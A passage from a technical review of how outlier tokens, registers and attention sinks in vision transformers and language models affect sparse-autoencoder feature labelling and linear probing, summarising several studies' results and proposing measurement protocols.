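Retraining a model with registers also produces a different model. Its ordinary patches seem to hold similar local information. In Darcet and colleagues' comparison, a linear model identified a patch's position 66.3% of the time without registers and 65.8% with them, and the error in reconstructing the patch's pixels was 15.9 without registers and 16.0 with them. But the two models may represent this information along different directions, so a feature from the retrained model may have no counterpart in the original, and studying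 the retrained model isn't enough to explain the original.

A test-time register keeps the original weights, which makes it the better choice in that situation, but it still changes what the model computes. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy stayed at 71.3% for the Base size and 76.4% for Large, though predictions for individual images could still differ. It would be sensible to compare the two models' outputs image by image before using a dictionary from the edited model to explain the original.

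Despite these limits, registers have an advantage over filtering for a dictionary of image content. Filtering leaves gaps where the outliers were, whereas registers leave every patch with a token of ordinary length that the dictionary can describe. For researchers who are free to choose their model, a version with trained registers is the easiest starting point if one is available.

### Learned sinks and gates in language models

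Some language models have a built-in substitute for the attention sink. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, each head has a learned number $b$ that competes with the attention scores $s_j$ of the real tokens:

$$\text{weight on token } i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With a learned sink, the weights on real tokens no longer have to add up to one, so a head can do almost nothing without attending to the first token. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a learned sink in a model with about 10 billion parameters in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*. It took over much of the attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. They left it out of their final design because it also did not consistently improve the model's predictions. A learned sink doesn't guarantee that the first token becomes ordinary, so anyone training an SAE on such a model should still check the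 first token's norm.

For a dictionary, the massive activations matter more than the attention pattern. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reduced these activations with gates, which also removed most of the attention sinks, and with changes to normalisation, which left the sinks in place. Normalising each block's output before adding it to the residual stream lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while the share of heads with sinks hardly changed (46.0% and 44.7%). Replacing normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate lowered the largest activation to 153 but raised the share of heads with sinks to 61.0%. Performance was about the same or slightly better in both cases. These models should be easier to describe with an SAE, but the researchers did not train one.

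## Telling apart the features of patches, outliers and registers

A feature that is most active on a patch of sky may describe the sky, a dog elsewhere in the photograph, or only the fact that the token is an outlier. Researchers have tried to separate these cases by counting each feature's activity by token type, by measuring how far a feature moves when the crop shifts, and by training a separate SAE on each type of token. Counting and the shift test help sort features, but neither shows what an outlier feature encodes. The separate SAEs gave the most dramatic numbers, but these are the hardest to interpret. Naming features from image patches is a particular problem for outliers, because these tokens hold little information about their own patch.

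### Counting activity by token type

The dictionary that Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2-base covers patches, registers and the CLS token together, so it can show which features belong to which kind of token. For each feature $i$, they averaged the activation $z_i$ at each of the 261 token positions $t$ over $N$ = 1.4 million images. They call the resulting list of averages the feature's footprint:

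$$\omega_i(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_i(n, t)$$

Dividing the footprint by its total gives shares $p_i(t)$ that add up to one. The entropy of these shares measures how evenly the feature's activity spreads over the positions:

$$H_i = -\sum_t p_i(t)\,\log_2 p_i(t)$$

A feature active only on the CLS token has an entropy of 0 bits, one equally active on the four registers has 2 bits, and one equally active everywhere has about 8. A feature confined to the left half of the grid still has 7 bits, so entropy only helps find candidates, and their footprints show where they are active.

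Most features had high entropy. Among the rest, Fel and colleagues found features for particular areas of the image, such as the left side or the bottom. One feature was active only on the CLS token, in every image, and seems to mark the token's identity. Hundreds of others were active only on registers.

Registers make up 1.5% of the tokens, so a few hundred of the 32,000 features is roughly their proportional share. The CLS token's share would be about 120 features, but only one feature is specific to it. The dictionary must therefore represent most of the CLS token's content with features that also activate on other tokens.

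A handful of features would be enough to mark which of the four registers a token is, so the hundreds of register-only features probably describe the image. In the images that activated these features most, Fel and colleagues saw lighting, motion blur, light patterns under water, artistic style and lens effects such as wide-angle distortion, none of which belongs to one object or place.

Three other features were weakly active throughout the dataset. They indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

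Position features are easy to confuse with outlier features. Darcet and colleagues found that outliers are more common near the image border. In the original DINOv2, outliers also form vertical stripes, which the researchers traced to how training resized the position vectors. At some positions, more than 20% of tokens were outliers. A feature that activates in stripes or along the border could therefore be responding to high norms instead of position.

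Another weakness of footprints is that they average the strength of activations instead of counting them. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on a tenth of the patches and 100 on one register. The register then accounts for 80% of the footprint, although 96% of the feature's activations are on patches. Registers can have very large norms, and Fel and colleagues measured higher average activations on registers and the CLS token than on patches. Counting how often a feature is active on each token type avoids the problem.

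This model has registers, so its dictionary can't show what outlier features look like. In a model without registers, a footprint over positions would spread outlier features across the grid, because outliers move from image to image. The counts would have to be grouped by token norm within each image instead of by position.

### What registers contain

In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) used linear models rather than an SAE to test whether registers describe an image's overall appearance. They trained the models to predict simple image properties from DINOv2's average patch token, with and without the four registers. Adding the registers raised the share of variance explained from 0.735 to 0.820 for the image's average colour, but only from 0.211 to 0.228 for a small thumbnail of the image, which depends on where things are.

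Drexlin and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct images from the registers alone. It recovered some of the colour and texture but lost most of the objects. They then used a network that receives both patches and registers, keeping one image's patches while gradually replacing its registers with another image's. Brightness moved towards the second image in 19 of 20 cases, and a measure related to sharpness did so in all 20. This is good independent support for Fel and colleagues' labels, though it shows what a new network can extract from registers, not how DINOv2 uses them.

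It also fits the earlier finding by Sun and colleagues that replacing registers with averages hardly affects classification, because lighting and blur rarely change an object's category. When Baxevanakis and colleagues gave a classifier the registers in addition to the CLS token and the average patch, accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points in the Small, Base and Large models.

Larger models may use their registers differently. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, restricted the CLS token's attention in the last layer to either patches or registers. In the Small and Base models, patches alone reproduced the normal result almost perfectly. In the giant model, registers alone came closer than patches alone. This seems to conflict with the averaging experiment, which also included the largest model. However, Lappe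 and Giese left out the information the CLS token had accumulated in earlier layers, and that information may be enough for classification. Either way, the register features of DINOv2-base may not be typical of DINOv2-g.

A register can also look constant across images even though its smaller coordinates vary. In the giant model, the register with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, because a few huge coordinates dominate it. Layer normalisation then shrinks those coordinates, so the attention block can use the smaller, image-dependent ones. An SAE trained on the raw register would mostly learn the constant part.

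Registers within a model can differ too. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that, in transformers that generate images directly as pixels, the registers with the highest norms contained the least information about the image, while those with moderate norms contained more varied information. This is a reason to count a feature's activity on each register separately.

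### Sorting features by how far they move

Ro and colleagues extended their shifted-crop test from outlier tokens to individual features. Their Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) measures how far a feature's activity moves over the image when the crop shifts by one patch. They compute it for each feature in four steps:

1. Find the five ImageNet validation images that activate the feature most.
2. Make two crops of each image, shifted by one patch, and run both through the model and the SAE.
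3. Record the feature's activation on every patch that the crops share, and rescale each of the two maps to sum to one.
4. Calculate the earth mover's distance between the maps, divide it by the diagonal of the shared grid, and average the result over the five images.

For a model with a grid of $p \times p$ patches, the score of feature $j$ is

$$\text{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\frac{\text{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big)}{(p-1)\sqrt{2}}$$

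where $M_{j,1}^{(m)}$ and $M_{j,2}^{(m)}$ are the two rescaled maps for image $m$. In CLIP L/14, the crops share 15 × 15 patches, so the diagonal is 21.2. A feature that stays on the dog's ear scores 0. If all of a feature's activity is on one patch of sky and jumps to another patch four places away, it scores 4/21.2, or 0.19.

In all three CLIP models, most features formed one large peak at low scores, with smaller peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues placed a cutoff between the large peak and the smaller ones, at 0.14 for B/16, 0.20 for L/14 and 0.13 for L/14 with 336-pixel input. The features above the cutoff, which I will call unstable, were much more active on outliers.

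| Model | Unstable share of dictionary | Unstable features, on outliers | Unstable features, on other tokens | Stable features, on outliers | Stable features, on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/16 | 29% | 83.5 | 1.7 | 10.4 | 31.5 |
| CLIP L/14 | 15% | 171.6 | 2.7 | 25.4 | 52.4 |
| CLIP L/14, 336-pixel input | 32% | 173.7 | 8.9 | 89.3 | 50.9 |

In B/16 and L/14, the stable features were less active on outliers than on other tokens. Length can't explain this, because outliers are long vectors and should generally produce larger activations. The score therefore separates two groups of features that respond to different kinds of token. The separation is weaker in the 336-pixel model, where stable features were also more active on outliers.

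Ro and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that a feature draws on the whole image. But the score measures only movement, and outliers move, so a feature that just marks outliers would also score high. The size of the unstable group is some evidence that it contains more than markers. An outlier in CLIP L/14 activates 14 features on average, while 4,881 features count as unstable. Marking outliers with a constant signal would need far fewer features. Some of the 4,881 may simply have noisy scores, since each score depends on only five images.

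### Subtracting each group before a probe

To find out what the two groups contribute, Ro and colleagues subtracted one group's part of the reconstruction from each patch token and trained linear probes on the result. With $G$ for the group, the altered token is

$$x' = x - \sum_{j \in G} z_j\, d_j$$

This leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in the token, so a poor reconstruction doesn't by itself damage the probe's input. However, the error may contain information from either group.

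| Model | Subtracted | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/16 | nothing | 74.8% | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| | unstable features | 75.5% | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| | stable features | 64.9% | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| CLIP L/14 | nothing | 80.8% | 26.7 | 0.803 |
| | unstable features | 81.3% | 26.4 | 0.799 |
| | stable features | 78.3% | 13.9 | 0.888 |
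| CLIP L/14, 336-pixel input | nothing | 80.7% | 24.9 | 0.806 |
| | unstable features | 82.1% | 24.0 | 0.789 |
| | stable features | 82.9% | 15.5 | 0.883 |

Subtracting the stable features harms segmentation, as we would expect if they describe individual patches. But the comparison is uneven, because stable features make up 68% to 85% of the dictionaries and, in CLIP L/14, supply at least 95% of the activation on ordinary patches. Subtracting almost everything the SAE represents about a patch would harm segmentation under nearly any theory. A fairer control would subtract random features that account for as much of the tokens' squared norm as the stable features do, but Ro and colleagues do not report one.

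The depth results are weaker evidence about the unstable features. Ro and colleagues attached the unaltered CLS token to every patch for this task, so the probe could still get information about the whole scene from that token.

Subtracting the unstable features improved classification in all three models. It can't have added information, so it must have made the remaining information easier for a linear probe to use. The classification probe received the average of all patch tokens, which a few outliers with very large norms can dominate. Subtracting the features behind those norms would reduce that effect. The gain therefore doesn't show that outlier features contain nothing useful.

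In the 336-pixel model, subtracting the stable features improved classification even more than subtracting the unstable ones did. Ro and colleagues suggest that unstable features become more useful for classification as models or input resolutions grow. Results from DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP2 partly support this, because the harm from subtracting stable features shrank as the models got larger. But the sorting also worked less well in the 336-pixel model. Many of its background patches have raised norms, and its outliers kept fairly high norms even without the unstable features. The outliers seem to share stable features with the background, so subtracting those features may have removed background clutter from the average.

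The segmentation result held in the Base models of the other families. Subtracting stable features lowered the score from 25.3 to 15.5 in DINOv2, from 26.5 to 8.4 in DeiT3 and from 35.6 to 16.9 in SigLIP2. Subtracting unstable features changed the score by less than one point.

### A separate dictionary for each token type

Varma and colleagues avoided sorting features by training separate SAEs on registers and on high-norm patches, using activations from layer 8 of DINOv2-small. The registers came from the version of the model that has them, and the high-norm patches from the version without registers. They set an SAE's five most active features to zero, put the resulting reconstruction back into the model, and measured how much the similarity to the original representation fell. They repeated this with the five least active features.

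| SAE | Five most active features | Five least active features |
|---|---|---|
| Registers only | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| High-norm patches only | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

Varma and colleagues conclude that register features are about 150 times as important as outlier features for keeping the representation stable. This is hard to accept as a statement about features, because the second column shows that the least active register features did almost as much harm as the most active ones.

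The SAEs allow six active features per token. If both sets of five came from the same six, they had at least four features in common, and similar results were inevitable. If the sets came from a whole image or included inactive features, they could be completely different. In that case, the harm probably came from replacing the registers with reconstructions, which both interventions do.

Those reconstructions were poor: their average cosine similarity to the original tokens was about 0.63, which leaves at least 60% of a typical token's squared norm unexplained. The experiment also lacked a baseline run that inserted the reconstruction without setting any feature to zero. If similarity fell by 47% in that run too, the five features would account for almost none of the drop. Subtracting only the chosen features' contributions, as Ro and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

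Poor reconstruction doesn't explain the whole difference, because the SAE for high-norm patches was about equally inaccurate and did little harm. But that intervention affected only about six of an image's 256 patches, whereas the register intervention affected all four registers, which every patch can attend to. Intervening on six random patches would have been a useful comparison.

The comparison also involves two different models. With SAEs trained on all tokens, the model with registers was already about 12 times as sensitive as the one without. The two effects need separating, but we can't simply divide the factor of 150 by 12, because some of the 12-fold difference may come from the registers themselves.

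Varma and colleagues partly agree with this reading. They found that after they disrupted more than one register, the same five features became the most active in every image. They conclude that the drop depends on disrupting the registers as a group, not on the meaning of the removed features. The experiment is reasonable evidence that this model is sensitive to large changes in its registers, but it doesn't rank the features inside them.

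It is even weaker evidence about outliers, because the high-norm patches were just the top 2.37% by norm and may be ordinary tokens. A norm histogram for layer 8 would show whether they are outliers.

### When the patch is the wrong place to look

To name each feature, Varma and colleagues showed Gemma 3, a model that can describe images, the nine patches that most activated the feature. For the high-norm patches, the descriptions mostly mentioned background and texture, and the researchers call these tokens a "texture sink". They also report a similar grouping after projecting the activations into CLIP's space, but give no scores for it.

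Such descriptions would be almost guaranteed for features of true outliers, because outliers tend to form on plain patches. The nine top patches would show sky, walls and grass whatever the feature encodes. Suppose a feature is active on outliers whenever there is a dog in the photograph. Its nine top patches might all be sky, and it would then be described as "smooth blue background", the same description that a feature that only marks outliers would get.

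Other measurements can separate these possibilities. The table shows what we would expect for a feature whose top patches are all sky.

| What the feature encodes | Activation on outliers in different images | After covering the dog | After shifting the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The texture of the patch | varies with the patch | stays the same | stays on the same pixels |
| The dog elsewhere in the image | varies with the image | falls | moves with the outlier |
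| Being an outlier | nearly constant | stays the same if an outlier remains | moves with the outlier |

Misleading patches are a wider problem in vision transformers. Attention moves information between tokens, so a feature can be most active on a patch that doesn't show what activated it. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature in CLIP L/14 that they named "Despair". It was most active on a patch of background, but the activation came from a pile of spilled pills and a frowning face. They traced it back through the SAE and the network to the input patches, using a method that divides the credit at each attention step.

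To test such tracing, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and added patches in order of their traced importance. In most layers, this restored a feature's activation faster than adding the patches where the feature had been most active. They also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Before layer 9, the only features with misleading locations were on the CLS token. At layer 22, about 14% of features had misleading locations. Outliers may cause some of these cases, since CLIP L/14 has massive activations from layer 13 onwards. But ordinary mixing through attention could produce the same trend.

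*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), which extends this method, gives another example from layer 22, a feature whose top patches seemed to have nothing in common. Tracing led to three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so the feature appears to represent "three". The paper also points out that a CLS feature has no top patch, because the CLS token has no location. Register features have no top patch for the same reason.

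Fel and colleagues found a related pattern in DINOv2, which they call "Elsewhere" features. These are active across most of the image outside an object, but only when the object is present. For each explanation, they tested 8,000 randomly masked versions of an image and found that hiding the object reduced the activation most. Such a feature would probably get a low CDS, because a broad area of activity barely changes when the crop shifts by one patch. A stable feature can therefore depend on something far from where it is active.

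Masking part of an image may cause an outlier to move into the masked area, because that area is plain. The feature's activation at the outlier's original patch would then fall just because the outlier had moved. Recording the feature's largest activation anywhere in the image avoids this problem.

### Global content or texture

Ro and colleagues associate outlier features with the whole image, while Varma and colleagues associate them with texture. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues selected the 2% of tokens with the highest norms at the output of DINOv2-small. Unlike the outliers of DINOv2-g, these tokens were about as useful as other patches for identifying an image's category. If the same is true at layer 8, Varma and colleagues' SAE mostly describes ordinary patches, which would help explain why they found textures.

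The evidence, including the direct probes of outlier tokens, suggests that clear outliers carry information about the whole image. When Ro and colleagues subtracted the stable features from CLIP L/14, classification accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points, while the segmentation score fell by almost half. What remained could still be used to identify the image but was much less useful for locating things in it. It also included the SAE's reconstruction error, so this result doesn't prove that the information was in the unstable features.

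The two descriptions may also overlap, since an image has an overall texture and colour. Drexlin and colleagues recovered both from registers, which seem to take over the role of outliers. An outlier might likewise describe the texture of the whole scene rather than that of its own patch. Reconstructing images from outlier tokens alone would test this, but nobody seems to have tried it.

### Labelling features by token type

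The following procedure combines the more reliable parts of these studies. It requires no retraining, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. **Label the tokens.** Mark each token as an ordinary patch, an outlier, the CLS token or a particular register. Use a norm cutoff that lies in a visible gap at the SAE's own layer. If there is no gap, don't label any tokens as outliers.
2. **Count activations.** For each feature, divide the share of its activations that fall on a token type by that type's share of all tokens. If outliers are 2% of tokens and account for 60% of a feature's activations, the ratio is 30. Use counts, because the strength of an activation depends on the token's norm.
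3. **Look for markers.** Compare the feature's activation on outliers from many different images. If it is nearly constant, or if the feature's direction lies close to PC1, the feature probably marks outliers and needs no label from image content.
4. **Shift the crop.** Check whether the feature stays on the same pixels or moves with the outliers. Use more than five images for features near the cutoff.
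5. **Choose the evidence for the label.** Image patches are a reasonable starting point for features of ordinary patches, with masking to catch "Elsewhere" features. For outlier, register and CLS features, use whole images and find the important areas by masking or tracing.
6. **Test the effect.** Subtract only the feature's own contribution and leave the reconstruction error in place. Compare the result with subtracting a random feature's contribution of similar size, on the same number of tokens in the same model.

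## Probing a model that has outlier tokens

The accuracy of a linear probe depends on which kind of token the researcher gives it. A probe can predict much more about the whole image from an outlier than from an ordinary patch token, and in some models much less about the token's own patch. Mixing the two kinds can therefore mislead the researcher about where the information is, and averaging or normalising the tokens first can change the result again.

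### Probing one token at a time

Darcet and colleagues ran images from 14 classification datasets through DINOv2-g and kept one patch token per image, picked at random from either the outliers or the ordinary patches. They then trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to predict the image's category from that token alone. For comparison, they did the same with the CLS token.

| Dataset | Ordinary patch | Outlier | CLS token |
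|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car models | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Bird species | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 37.7% | 78.5% | 78.6% |
| Scenes (Places205) | 53.1% | 55.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

Outlier tokens did better than ordinary patch tokens on all 14 datasets, and the gap was largest on datasets whose categories look alike. An ordinary patch token probably picks up enough from its surroundings to show that the image contains an aircraft, but rarely enough to tell one model of aircraft from another.

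On ImageNet, outliers were only 3 points ahead of ordinary patches and 17 points behind the CLS token, although they nearly matched the CLS token on several other datasets. Places205 shows a similar pattern. These two datasets have by far the most training images, so the way the probes were trained may have contributed to the gap, but the paper doesn't explain it.

In DINOv2-L, the ImageNet gap was much larger. Jiang and colleagues measured 73.3% accuracy for a patch at the centre of the image, 84.5% for an outlier and 85.6% for the CLS token. The central patch is a strong baseline because it often lies on the main object.

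Darcet and colleagues also tested how much information DINOv2-g's tokens contain about their own patches. A linear probe identified the patch's position in the grid for 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of outliers. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.79 patches for ordinary tokens and 5.09 for outliers. A second probe reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.38 for ordinary tokens and 25.23 for outliers.

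### Which results hold in other models

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated all three tests on six models, treating the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers. DINOv2-S has no real outliers at its output, so it serves as a control.

| Model | Position accuracy: ordinary | Position accuracy: outlier | Pixel error: ordinary | Pixel error: outlier | ImageNet: ordinary | ImageNet: outlier |
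|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 45.5% | 7.6% | 337 | 926 | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% | 8.2% | 573 | 984 | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5% | 7.1% | 801 | 1,506 | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2-S (control) | 28.1% | 19.2% | 383 | 522 | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% | 13.4% | 3,945 | 3,687 | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% | 100.0% | 3,826 | 5,132 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The classification result is well supported. Outliers scored 10 to 18 points higher in the three standard ViTs that have them, compared with 1.4 points in the control. The pixel result also holds in those three models, but some of the difference may have another cause, because high-norm tokens had a 36% larger pixel error even in DINOv2-S.

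The position result holds clearly only in DINOv2-g. In DeiT3-M, probes predicted position about equally accurately from outlier and ordinary tokens. In OpenCLIP-B, they were slightly more accurate on outliers, but their average error on outliers was larger, at 6.38 patches compared with 3.87 on ordinary tokens. Always guessing the centre of the image would have given an average error of 5.35 patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues count OpenCLIP-B as support for the original finding, but it doesn't support that finding on accuracy, the measure they say they prioritise.

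The position probe's perfect score in PVT-b2 may be misleading. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute it to the model's convolutions, which preserve spatial layout. But PVT-b2's output grid has only 49 positions, so an outlier rate of 2% means about one outlier per image. If that outlier were nearly always in the same place, a probe could score 100% by recognising that the token is an outlier. Counting the outliers at each position would show whether they are concentrated in one place.

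Probes classify images nearly as accurately from registers as from outliers. A probe on the register of a model that Darcet and colleagues trained with one register identified aircraft models with 71.1% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for outliers in the version without registers. Ordinary patches scored about 15% in both versions. In DINOv2-L, Jiang and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% for a trained register and 84.5% for a test-time register.

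### How two outliers can mislead a probe

Suppose half the photographs in a set show a dog, and a researcher wants to know whether the background alone reveals which ones. The researcher takes the ten plainest patches from each photograph, and two of the ten are outliers.

The probe reads the tokens along one direction. Every token has random noise along it, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The eight ordinary tokens have only this noise, so they contain no information about the dog. The two outliers also have a signal of +1 if the photograph shows a dog and −1 if it doesn't. Ordinary tokens have a norm of about 1, and outliers about 10.

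| What the probe receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One ordinary background token | 50% |
| One outlier | 98% |
| One of the ten tokens at random | 60% |
| The average of the ten tokens | 90% |
| The average after dividing each token by its norm | 56% |

When the probe is given a random token, it is right 98% of the time on the two outliers and half the time on the other eight, so its overall accuracy is about 60%. Over 1,000 test photographs, that is far too high to be luck, so the researcher might conclude that background patches contain weak evidence of a dog.

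Averaging makes the error worse. It reduces the signal from 1 to 0.2 but also the noise from 0.5 to 0.16, and accuracy rises to 90%. If the researcher divides each token by its norm first, the signal in the average falls to 0.02 while the noise stays at about 0.14, and accuracy drops to 56%. The same ten patches seem to contain almost no information about the dog or a great deal, depending on the pooling and normalisation.

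### Random tokens, averages and normalisation

If a researcher picks tokens at random from the whole image, outliers barely affect the result. In DINOv2-g, 2.37% of tokens are outliers. By Darcet and colleagues' figures for aircraft classification, replacing that share of ordinary tokens with outliers would raise the average accuracy only from 17.1% to about 18.6%. Outliers matter more when the selection rule favours them, as when a researcher chooses plain patches or the patches that receive the most attention from the CLS token. A map of a probe's output at every patch can also mislead, because the probe may confidently predict "dog" in an empty sky.

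Averaging all the patches gives outliers much more influence. For example, 250 ordinary tokens of norm 1 that point in unrelated directions add up to a vector of length about 16, while six outliers of norm 10 that share a direction add up to one of length 60. Real patch tokens partly share a direction, so the imbalance is usually smaller.

A linear probe can often compensate for such an imbalance by giving the outliers' shared direction a weight near zero. Delisle and Tan averaged the activations of up to 64 tokens per text in eight language models and trained probes on four tasks that involved classifying sentiment, emotion or news topic. Removing PC1 from the activations changed the average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model.

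This result may not carry over to vision transformers. In many language models, outliers are at the start of every text, so they add nearly the same vector to every average. In a vision transformer, the number of outliers varies from image to image, so their contribution to the average varies too. Ro and colleagues found that subtracting outlier-related features made CLIP's average patch easier to classify, which suggests that this variation can do some harm.

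Normalising each token stops outliers from dominating an average, but it also shrinks the image-dependent part of each outlier. A probe on single outliers can compensate with larger weights, unless its training penalises them. A low score on normalised outliers may therefore reflect the penalty more than a lack of information. Many models also apply a layer normalisation after the last layer, so "output tokens" can mean tokens from before or after that step. Baxevanakis and colleagues, for example, measured norms before the final normalisation but do not make clear whether the tokens they probed also came from before it.

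Using only the CLS token, as Olson and colleagues did, avoids all of these problems but gives no information about individual patches.

### Other explanations for the difference

Outliers differ from other tokens in more than their norm, so some of the measured gaps could have other causes.

Outliers usually sit on uniform background, which should make their pixels easier to reconstruct and their category harder to guess. In the probes, their pixels were harder to reconstruct and their category was easier to guess, so this confound strengthens the main findings. Differences in how plain the patches are may also explain the control result, because the high-norm patches in DINOv2-S differed more from their neighbours and so were probably harder to reconstruct.

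An image with a large plain background may be easier to classify than a cluttered one. If the outlier probe uses only images with outliers and the ordinary probe uses all images, the comparison isn't fair. Baxevanakis and colleagues avoided this by drawing both kinds of token from 200,000 images that each had at least one outlier. This training set is much smaller than ImageNet, which probably explains why their CLS accuracy for DINOv2-g was 81.6%, below the original 86.0%.

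If the cutoff for flagging outlier tokens is too low, ordinary tokens dilute the outlier group. Suppose a probe scores 80% on outliers and 20% on ordinary patches. If half of the flagged tokens are ordinary, the probe scores only 50% on the flagged group. In DINOv2-L, outliers shrink in the last layer, so it is better to label the tokens at an earlier layer, even if the probe uses the model's output.

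For position and pixels, both teams appear to have trained one probe on all tokens and then split its scores by token type. Such a probe mainly fits the ordinary tokens, because they make up about 98% of the data. Its poor results on outliers show that it can't read local information from them the way it does from ordinary tokens, but outliers could still hold that information in another form. A probe trained only on outliers would be a fairer test.

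The test-time register has no patch of its own and is present in every image, so its 84.5% classification accuracy can't come from the pixels of a particular patch or from a favourable selection of images. The information must have reached it from other tokens inside the network.

### What PC1 predicts in language models

If outliers mostly produce PC1, we can ask how much a probe could learn from PC1 alone. Delisle and Tan fitted linear models to predict four quantities for each token in eight language models, using either PC1 alone or the activation without PC1. The table shows the share of variation that the linear models explained on new text, where 1 is perfect.

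| Quantity | PC1 alone | Activation without PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (how uncertain the next-token prediction is) | 0.02–0.06 | 0.60–0.78 |
| Frequency of the current token in the training text | 0.00–0.01 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Position in the text | 0.17–0.26 | 0.68–0.95 |
| Surprisal (how unexpected the next token is) | 0.02–0.32 | 0.19–0.34 |

PC1 alone therefore predicts entropy and frequency poorly, while the rest of the activation predicts both well. The main exception is surprisal in Llama-3.1-8B, where PC1 alone scored 0.32, more than the rest of the activation.

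That exception may be another case of mixed token types. In Llama, PC1 mostly separates the start token from all others, and the first word of a text is usually hard to predict. A probe that only detects the start token would therefore partly predict surprisal. The same could be true of position, since the first token is an outlier in many of these models. Repeating the test without start tokens would show how well PC1 still predicts surprisal and position.

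The near-zero scores for frequency could understate its relationship with PC1. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 explained only 0.2% of the variation in frequency, despite their rank correlation of about 0.54. A few outliers with enormous PC1 values can determine the slope of a linear fit and leave almost no variation in its predictions for ordinary tokens. A rank correlation doesn't have this weakness. For first tokens alone, however, the rank correlation was −0.62, so a single figure for all tokens hides opposite relationships in different token types.

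Removing PC1 can also improve a probe. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe for entropy scored 0.62 on the full activation and 0.78 without PC1. As with the outlier-related features in CLIP, the dominant direction must have made the rest of the activation harder for a linear model to use.

PC1 can even distort a common control, which is to compare a direction with random ones. Nearly every random direction has a small component along PC1, and PC1 is so large that this component can dominate the result. In GPT-2, PC1 scored 0.057 for entropy and the 95th percentile of random directions was 0.062, so PC1 could look no more informative than a random direction. When Delisle and Tan used only random directions perpendicular to PC1, the 95th percentile fell to 0.013.

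### Probes on SAE features

PC1 bypass makes an SAE's top-ranked features more reproducible, but it hardly affects probes. On the same four text-classification tasks, Delisle and Tan chose the 20 features whose activity was most informative about the label, averaged their activations over each text and trained a logistic regression on the averages. The average difference between bypass and standard features ranged from −0.31 to +0.95 percentage points across eight models, and from −2.4 to +3.1 points on individual tasks.

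The feature selection method probably explains this. Tiles rank high by ablation because removing one breaks a cancellation. But a tile active on the first token of every text is equally active in positive and negative reviews, so it doesn't help predict the label and won't be selected. Tiling therefore affects probing less than it affects ablation rankings. The choice of token still matters in some models. When the probe used only the last token of each text, bypass raised accuracy in Pythia-160M from 55.9% to 61.8%, although most other models changed by less than 1 point.

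Whitening the activations before training seems to help more. According to Delisle and Tan's summary, Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) found that it improved sparse probing for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, even though it made reconstruction worse.

### Cosine similarity

Some methods compare tokens directly instead of training a probe, for example by finding the patches most similar to a chosen one. These methods usually use cosine similarity, which a few large coordinates can dominate. Delisle and Tan credit this finding to Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), who studied language models.

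Outlier tokens share a few huge coordinates, so a cosine-similarity search that starts from one would mostly return other outliers, whatever their images show. Unlike a trained probe, cosine similarity has no learned weights that could reduce the influence of those coordinates. Dividing each token by its norm doesn't help, because cosine similarity already divides by the norm. Removing the shared direction does help, because the comparison then depends on the remaining coordinates.

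### A protocol for probing patches

1. Report accuracy separately for ordinary patches, outliers, registers and the CLS token. Give the cutoff and the number of tokens in each group.
2. Train one probe on all tokens and another on each group. If the shared probe fails on outliers but their own probe succeeds, the information is present in a different form.
3. Draw the ordinary patches and outliers from the same images. Match them by similarity to their neighbours and by distance from the border. For a closer match, use Jiang and colleagues' method to turn a chosen patch into an outlier, then compare the same patch before and after.
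4. For position probes, include a baseline that knows only the token type and how often that type occurs at each position.
5. State the layer, whether the tokens come from before or after the final normalisation, how they were pooled, and whether the probe's training penalises large weights. If the result depends on an average, repeat it without the outliers.
6. Repeat the experiment with a test-time register, and leave the register out of any average. If background patches no longer predict the category, the original result probably came from the outliers. A model trained with registers is a useful second check, but its weights differ, so a change in accuracy could have other causes.
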